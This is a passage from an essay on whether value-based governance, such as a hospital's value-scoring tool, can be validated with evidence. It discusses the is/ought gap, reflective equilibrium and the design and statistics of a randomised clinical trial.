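Self-reports can mislead because people are often wrong about what affected them. After the experiment on X, about 10% of participants described a positive experience, often for reasons unrelated to the extension, such as the site seeming better organised. In the toolkit workshops, participants called their brainstorming "more critical" and "more efficient", but nobody measured either. Warmth towards the other party is also self-reported, and someone whose rating changes by 2 degrees may vote and choose friends as before.

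Of the 5,626 people who began the screening for the experiment on X, only 22% completed the study. Many had the wrong device or saw too little political content, and others dropped out. People who use X only on their phones could not take part. Random assignment makes the comparison between the remaining participants fair, but they may not be typical of X users.

Short trials can mislead because people may use a tool differently once it is no longer new. Alexandria's users re-ranked their feeds about seven times in ten minutes, a rate few people would keep up for a year. Doctors may study every score in the first week and click past them by the tenth. A short trial can also miss a benefit if people need time to learn how to use the tool. Researchers can check for both problems by running a longer trial and comparing the effect from month to month.

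The 91% fall in exposure on X was measured with the same model scores that decided which posts to move, so it doesn't account for posts the model missed. Suppose a feed contains 100 hostile posts, and the model recognises 60 of them and moves 55 out of sight. Exposure would fall by 92% according to the model's scores, but the real fall would be 55%. The warmth ratings do not have this problem because they came from people.

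A hospital could easily mistake a higher autonomy score for an improvement in patients' autonomy. If the medical team itself records whether it informed patients and avoided pressuring them, the score may rise because the team has learned which answers raise it. To find out whether autonomy improved, the hospital could have someone outside the team, who has not seen the scores, ask patients what they understood about their treatment and whether they felt free to refuse it.

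## Whether value-sensitive governance can be validated empirically

A sceptic can accept every result in the previous section and still deny that evidence could ever validate governance by values. The argument runs as follows:

1. To validate something is to show that it meets a standard of success.
2. When an institution chooses its rules by their effect on values, the standard of success is itself a value.
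3. No observation can establish a value.
4. So nobody can validate governance by values with evidence.

The dispute over ethics benchmarks for language models was a special case of this argument, which applies to any rule, for people or machines, that someone defends by appealing to a value.

### What researchers can test without settling the value

Validation needs a standard, as all testing does. Researchers testing a blood pressure drug, for example, may judge it by whether it reduces strokes. They can observe that strokes kill and disable people, but not that this is bad, so if the sceptic's argument were right, nobody could validate a medicine either. The sceptic may reply that everyone thinks strokes are bad, while people disagree about how much autonomy matters. This difference makes the drug's standard less disputed, but agreeing that strokes are bad is still not the same as observing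 it.

The claim that the standard is itself a value is true of justification, but not of fidelity or effect. A programmer who thinks autonomy is overrated can still check whether the autonomy score uses all three of the hospital's rules. Counting a tool's effects may require judgement, such as whether a doctor's remark amounted to pressure, but researchers can write down their criteria and measure how often two assessors agree.

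The philosopher Carl Hempel made a similar distinction in *Science and Human Values* (1960). Suppose research showed that strict upbringing makes children anxious and resentful, while permissive upbringing makes them happy and resourceful. This would establish that permissive upbringing is better *if* the aim is happy and resourceful children. Hempel calls this an instrumental judgement, which is testable because it only links a means to an end. A categorical judgement, that people ought to pursue this end, is not testable in the same way. For example, the claim that showing doctors these scores leads to more decisions that respect patients' wishes is instrumental, while the claim that hospitals ought to respect patients' wishes is categorical.

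### Whether an observation can establish a value

To show the limits of factual knowledge, Hempel imagines consulting a demon that knows every law of nature and the state of the whole universe. The demon could describe all the consequences of each choice, but the person asking would still have to decide which set of consequences was best.

Gilbert Harman gives a different argument in *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of a 1977 book. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." This thought is evidence for the physicist's theory because the best explanation of it includes a real proton that caused the trail. Someone else turns a corner, sees children setting fire to a cat, and immediately judges that this is wrong. The scene and the observer's moral upbringing seem enough to explain that judgement, without adding that the act really is wrong.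 The judgement is therefore evidence about the observer, but apparently not about morality.

Nicholas Sturgeon disagrees. He argues, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* outlines, that Harman would be wrong if moral facts helped to explain any belief or observation. A historian might say, for example, that patients protested because a hospital had treated them unjustly. Harman's answer to such cases is that people's *belief* in the injustice would explain the protest equally well.

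In *Moral Confirmation vs. Moral Explanation*, McGrath (2021) rejects the assumption that an observation can confirm only what helps to explain it. A falling barometer seems to support her, since it is evidence of rain tomorrow even though tomorrow's rain does not explain today's reading. But a barometer is reliable because low pressure affects both the reading and the weather. Someone who treats moral judgements as evidence still has to say what connects them to moral truth.

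Many moral arguments contain factual claims that anyone can test, so a hospital can examine those claims before philosophers settle the moral questions. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, the philosopher John Rawls gives the example of the Inquisition, whose defenders argued that heretics caused other people to be damned. Rawls replies that no evidence supports this, and that it is unjust to override one person's interests for the sake of others' without good evidence that those interests conflict. Similarly, a ward might withhold bad news because its staff believe that patients who hear it give up. If researchers found that informed patients do no worse, the staff would lose their reason for the rule, whatever they thought about autonomy.

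Facts can also change what people value. Hempel notes that someone may care less about a goal after learning that it has terrible side effects, or that it rules out another goal. The discovery gives the person a reason to reconsider the value, though it does not refute it.

### Getting from data about people to a standard

Builders of AI systems often face the gap between "is" and "ought" when they design systems to learn values from people's behaviour. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel argues that studying what people do or believe is not enough to work out what ought to happen, and that even if a machine learns from a moral expert, someone still has to choose the expert. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), Kim, Donaldson and Hooker find that many designers move from "is" to "ought" without noticing, and recommend systems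 that combine ethical principles with observation.

*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) considers bridging the gap by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values. With that premise, a survey of people's values does lead to a conclusion about machines, but the conclusion may be bad. For example, if few people tell the truth, a machine built on this premise may learn to lie.

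The hospital researchers in Barcelona, who plan to base their formulas on clinicians' answers, need their own premise, that protocols ought to serve clinicians' values. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assuming a moral framework and using data to fill in its details only moves the gap. This is correct, but moving it is useful because a patient can dispute a written premise much more easily than one implicit in a fitted formula.

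The sceptic's argument therefore shows only that evidence alone cannot justify governance by values, because at least one premise has to be a value judgement. Hempel adds that such a premise need not be permanent. Scientists who test a theory have to accept some observations without checking them further, although they may question them later. Similarly, people can accept a value as settled for one decision and reconsider it for the next. Hempel calls these temporary stopping points "relative ultimates".

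Philosophers have proposed several ways to support the value premise without observing that it is true, and each gives some role to evidence.

### Adjusting principles and judgements to each other

Rawls thought that moral judgements could be objective if people had a reasonable method for validating them, whether or not values exist as things in the world. His 1951 method has four steps:

1. **Choose competent judges.** They need ordinary intelligence, knowledge of the facts, an open mind, and the ability to imagine what other people's interests mean to them.
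2. **Collect their considered judgements.** These concern real conflicts in which the judge has nothing to gain or fear and everyone involved has had a chance to speak. The judge must feel certain, and other competent judges must reach the same verdict in similar cases.
3. **Find principles that would give the same verdicts.**
4. **Test the principles.** Good ones win acceptance after open discussion and resolve new cases. They sometimes also convince the judges that an earlier verdict was a mistake.

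The last step leads to what Rawls later called reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree. Suppose a hospital starts with the principle that doctors must always follow a patient's recorded wishes. Five years ago, a woman wrote that she never wanted a ventilator, because she dreaded depending on one for life. She is now unconscious with pneumonia and would probably need a ventilator for three days. If the staff are sure they should treat her, they might revise the principle to cover only situations the patient had in mind.

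The next patient has refused blood transfusions for religious reasons, and a doctor claims that the patient never imagined bleeding this badly. The staff reject this excuse and revise the principle again, so that doctors may set aside a recorded wish only if there is independent evidence, such as a conversation with relatives, that the patient had a different situation in mind.

Rawls counts as evidence both stable judgements from varied people and a principle's success in cases that nobody used to write it. The questionnaire planned at Hospital del Mar would be weak evidence by these standards, because its cases are synthetic and all its judges are clinicians. Rawls specifically warns against treating moral competence as belonging to one social group.

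The obvious weakness is that people who start with the same prejudice can end up with a perfectly consistent version of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, one study found that the order and framing of cases influenced even professional philosophers. A hospital can check for order effects by varying the order of cases between judges. A prejudice that all the judges share is harder to detect.

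Defenders of reflective equilibrium answer that its "wide" form requires people to consider rival principles and relevant science as well as their own opinions, so evidence of bias becomes a reason to revise a judgement. Critics say that a method that can accommodate every objection gives no guidance. McPherson's *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium* goes further and argues that the method cannot do what people want a moral methodology to do.

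The method seems more useful for finding mistakes than for certifying success. If a principle keeps conflicting with judgements that people are still sure of after thinking about both, there is reason to doubt the principle. But fitting all of those judgements doesn't show that a principle is right, because the judgements may have overlooked something too.

*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) recommends the method for language models, arguing that a careful process can justify a model's values in a way that tests of its output cannot. A hospital could apply this to its own tool by asking the makers which clinicians' judgements they discarded and why.

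### Informed endorsement by the people affected

A more democratic approach is to ask the people affected by a rule whether they accept it. Sierra wants the values in AI systems to be transparent and open to debate. For a hospital tool, the evidence would be what patients, relatives and staff say after learning how it scores treatments, what it has changed, and what its critics think of it. Their acceptance would be stronger evidence if they still accepted the tool a year later and could easily turn it off.

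People may also approve of a system because it has shaped what they want. Suppose a tool gives low scores to intensive treatment near the end of life, and doctors gradually stop mentioning such treatment. Patients would then rarely ask for it, and would say in a survey that they were satisfied. *Justice After Identity* (2026) describes a similar danger, "alignment-induced consensus", with language models.

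Researchers can partly check whether the tool has created some of its own support by asking patients at hospitals without it the same questions and telling both groups about every available treatment. If 80% of patients endorse the tool's standard where it is in use and only 50% do elsewhere, the tool may have influenced their views, or patients with experience of it may understand it better. Interviews could help distinguish these explanations, but no survey can establish which group's preferences are right.

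Average approval ratings also hide the objections of minorities. If 90% of patients want to decide alone and 10% want their families to decide with them, a tool that penalises family involvement will still have a high average. The hospital should report the results for each group and find out whether the objectors have a complaint that the majority could not reasonably dismiss. *Justice After Identity* fits this case well because it treats preferences as evidence about how to align a system but not as the final standard.

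### Legitimacy through fair procedure

People who disagree about a value may still agree on a fair way to choose a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes a tradition that justifies moral rules from an impartial point of view, where nobody can favour their own interests. No hospital committee is fully impartial, but it can come closer by excluding people with a financial interest in the tool, including patients as voting members, publishing its reasons, and letting anyone appeal.

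Much of this is easy to verify. An auditor can count how many appeals came from patients and how many succeeded. But institutions can satisfy such criteria without changing anything. *Implementing clinical ethics committees as a complex intervention*, a feasibility study in community care, set targets that included at least six committee meetings a year and at least two ethics cases discussed in the final 12 months. Meeting these targets shows that a committee exists and is working, but a committee could meet them all without improving any patient's care.

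Fair procedures can also produce bad rules, so they are better at settling who may decide than whether a decision was right. A board on which every patient group has a vote could decide, nine to one, to stop paying for interpreters. The vote may give staff a reason to follow the rule for now, but it does not show that the rule is fair to patients who need interpreters. Sierra mentions Antigone, who buried her brother although the law of the city forbade it. Even if the citizens had passed that law in a fair vote, she could have accepted the vote as binding on the city and still thought the law was wrong.

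### Agreement between rival theories

A value premise also gains support if people with very different moral theories accept it for their own reasons. In his later work, Rawls calls this an overlapping consensus. For example, a utilitarian may want doctors to follow patients' recorded wishes because patients will otherwise avoid hospitals, while a Kantian wants the same thing out of respect for patients as rational agents. A hospital could have a defender of each theory judge a set of cases separately, then count how often their verdicts match. If they all reach the same verdict on a case, that verdict does not depend on which of their theories is correct.

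The result depends on which theories are included. Three theories that focus only on the patient will agree that relatives have no say, and adding a theory centred on families could end the consensus. Theories also tend to agree on easy cases and disagree on the cases where a hospital most needs help. Agreement may not last, either. If a study showed that ignoring patients' recorded wishes does not make people avoid hospitals, a utilitarian would lose one reason to follow those wishes, while a Kantian's reasons would be unaffected.

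These approaches test a value premise in ways it could fail. People may reject it once they understand it, or it may conflict with judgements they will not give up. A designer who has tried to refute a premise in these ways and failed has better reason to use it than one who never tried. None of the approaches derives a value from an observation, so they do not refute the sceptic on that point.

### A trial of value feedback in a hospital

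Once a hospital has settled, for now, on the value that treatment should respect patients' recorded wishes, it can test whether a tool that gives doctors value scores serves that value. There is some precedent for such a trial in *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*, in which Chen, Chu and colleagues (2014) used randomisation to study a service where human advisers help with difficult decisions. But such designs are not yet the norm, and *Clinical ethics consultations*, a review of 48 studies, describes progress towards rigorous evaluation as limited.

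The hospital randomly assigns clinicians to two groups. Both groups see the patient's recorded wishes on the screen before each decision, but only one sees the value scores, so being reminded of the wishes cannot by itself explain a difference between the groups. The trial counts only wishes that patients recorded before the screen first opened, because the tool could change how many wishes doctors write down, which would make the groups no longer comparable.

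*Do we understand the intervention?* lists outcomes used in controlled trials of ethics support, including mortality, length of stay, hospital costs, consensus and satisfaction. For several of these, it isn't obvious whether a higher or lower figure is better. A shorter stay may mean that doctors respected a patient's refusal of treatment or that they gave up too early. As a main outcome, the share of decisions that respect patients' recorded wishes is closer to the value at stake.

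Assessors who did not define the tool's values judge whether each decision respected the patient's wishes. They do not know which group the clinician was in. Their independence from the tool matters because, as Rawls explains, judgements that people reached by applying a principle are not a fair test of it. Assessors trained on the tool's formula would mostly confirm that the tool follows that formula.

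*Leveraging the electronic health record to identify delivery of goal-concordant care* describes a method that could help test value-aware systems. Pairs of doctors independently read the notes of seriously ill patients and classified the aim of the care they received as comfort, better or stable function, longer life, or unclear. The researchers then compared these classifications with the goal each patient had discussed. The doctors agreed on the care received 95% of the time (a kappa of 0.92). This shows that the method is consistent, but two doctors can agree and still misread what a patient wanted. According to the paper, nobody has yet validated a way to measure whether care matches patients' goals.

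Researchers also ask patients to assess their own care. *Patient-Centered Measures of Goal Concordance in Geriatrics and Palliative Care* separates what the patient preferred, what treatment they had, how well the two matched, and whether the patient got the outcome they wanted. A man may have the operation he asked for but never go home, even though going home was his reason for having it. A tool can be expected to improve the match between preference and treatment, but often not the patient's chance of getting the outcome they wanted.

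Interviews should include people who recovered. *Effectiveness of a complex regional advance care planning intervention*, the protocol for a randomised trial in nursing homes, criticises earlier studies because they often looked back only at people who had died. Relatives can answer for patients who have died or cannot communicate, but researchers should report these answers separately, since relatives may not know what the patient wanted.

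The trial also has to last long enough for differences between the groups to appear. *Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making in Palliative and End-of-Life Dementia Care* reports a trial of a decision aid for nursing home residents with advanced dementia. After three months, families and staff agreed on the main goal of care about equally often in both groups, but the groups differed by nine months or the resident's death.

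An independent panel checks whether the tool delayed urgent treatment and whether any patients lost care they wanted. Finding no serious harm in 700 decisions would not prove the tool safe, because by a standard rule of thumb the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3 in 700, or about 1 in 230.

### How many decisions, and what counts as failure

Suppose clinicians without the scores respect recorded wishes in 60% of decisions, and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 70%. Both figures are invented. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, it needs:

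decisions per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

This assumes that the decisions are independent of each other, but decisions by the same clinician tend to be alike. If each clinician contributes 20 decisions and the correlation between those decisions is 0.05, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95. The hospital then needs about 689 decisions per group, which takes 35 clinicians per group.

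Clinicians on the same ward may also copy one another, so the tool could influence people who never see it. Randomising whole teams would reduce this, but with 100 decisions per team and the same correlation, the required sample size rises to about 2,100 per group.

Before the trial starts, the hospital publishes a rule for interpreting the result. With 35 clinicians per group, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so the rule might give these verdicts:

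| Change in decisions that respect wishes | Range consistent with the data | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| +10 points | +3 to +17 | Success, if the tool does no serious harm |
| +5 points | −2 to +12 | Inconclusive |
| +2 points | −5 to +9 | Failure, because a 10-point rise is unlikely |

In this version, any result below 3 points counts as failure. A tool with no effect would fail about 79% of the time, and one that really added 10 points would fail about 2.5% of the time. The hospital also counts the tool as a failure if significantly fewer patients say their care matched their wishes, whatever the assessors find. Without such a rule, a disappointed team could search the data until it found a ward where the scores seemed to help.

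Choosing these error rates is a value judgement. Hempel points out that a rule for accepting hypotheses requires someone to decide how bad each kind of mistake would be. The trial allows a 20% chance of missing a real 10-point rise, but only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. This makes sense for an expensive tool that might delay treatment. For a cheap and harmless reminder, a hospital might reasonably accept more false positives to miss fewer real benefits.

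A successful trial would show that the scores helped doctors follow recorded wishes. It would not show that following them is always right, but it could provide evidence on that question. If the assessors decided that doctors had respected the wishes of the woman with pneumonia by withholding the ventilator, but her family said she would have been horrified, the hospital would have a reason to revise its standard. It should apply the new standard only to the next trial, because changing the standard partway through a trial can make a failure look like a success.

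### Testing a whole set of rules

A value-aware system could eventually help revise all of a hospital's protocols, and Sierra suggests that such systems could also certify whether an institution meets its stated values. That certification would not show what effects the institution's rules have. Showing those effects would require a trial of the whole rule system, which is much harder to run than a trial of one tool.

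Few institutions are comparable, so a randomized trial of governance rules may be too small to give strong statistical evidence. Suppose researchers randomly pick three of six hospitals to adopt new rules. There are only 20 ways to pick them, so even if those three did better than all the others, a two-sided test based on the random draw could not give a p-value below 2 in 20, or 0.10. If they pick four of eight hospitals, there are 70 possible draws, and the lowest p-value is about 0.03.

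More patients would not solve the problem. If the correlation between decisions in the same hospital were 0.05, even a million decisions from one hospital would carry no more information than 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 independent ones, and detecting the rise from 60% to 70% would take at least 18 hospitals per group. If the correlation were 0.01, it would take at least four, so researchers should estimate the correlation before they recruit anyone.

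They could instead introduce the rules at one hospital after another, in random order, and compare each hospital with its own past and with hospitals that don't have the rules yet. This makes better use of a few hospitals, but it takes years, and the analysis has to separate the effect of the rules from the effects of everything else that changes in that time.

People also adapt to rules, as simulated taxpayers do when they start to evade a tax. If a new rule requires patients' wishes to be recorded before they enter intensive care, busy doctors may start collecting them at admission with a two-minute form. The share of decisions that match the record would then rise because patients ticked whatever box the doctor suggested. Outside interviewers could check for this by asking a sample of patients what they wanted and comparing the answers with the forms. They would need to repeat the check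 every year, since staff may take time to discover the shortcut.

A set of rules also changes many things at once, so the hospital can't tell from a good overall result which rules caused it. If a rule affects only one department, the hospital can test it there in a separate randomised trial. It must test rules that depend on each other together, such as those for admitting patients to intensive care and discharging them.

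Values may change before an evaluation is finished. Sierra describes societies as continually reinterpreting and renegotiating their values through public debate, laws and everyday life. Suppose a hospital respects patients' autonomy in 60% of decisions in the first year and 70% in the fifth. Between those years, it changed its definition of autonomy to allow for patients who want their families to decide with them. If assessors apply the new definition to the first year's cases and get 68%, only 2 of the 10 percentage points come from a change in practice. The hospital should keep its old case records and rescore them whenever a definition changes.

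Patients can ask a doctor to ignore a tool's scores, but they cannot opt out of the rules that decide who gets an intensive care bed. Evidence that the rules work on average is a poor justification to offer someone who loses a bed because of them. Fair procedure and a working appeal therefore matter more for whole rule systems than for an advisory tool, especially while the evidence that these systems work is still weak.
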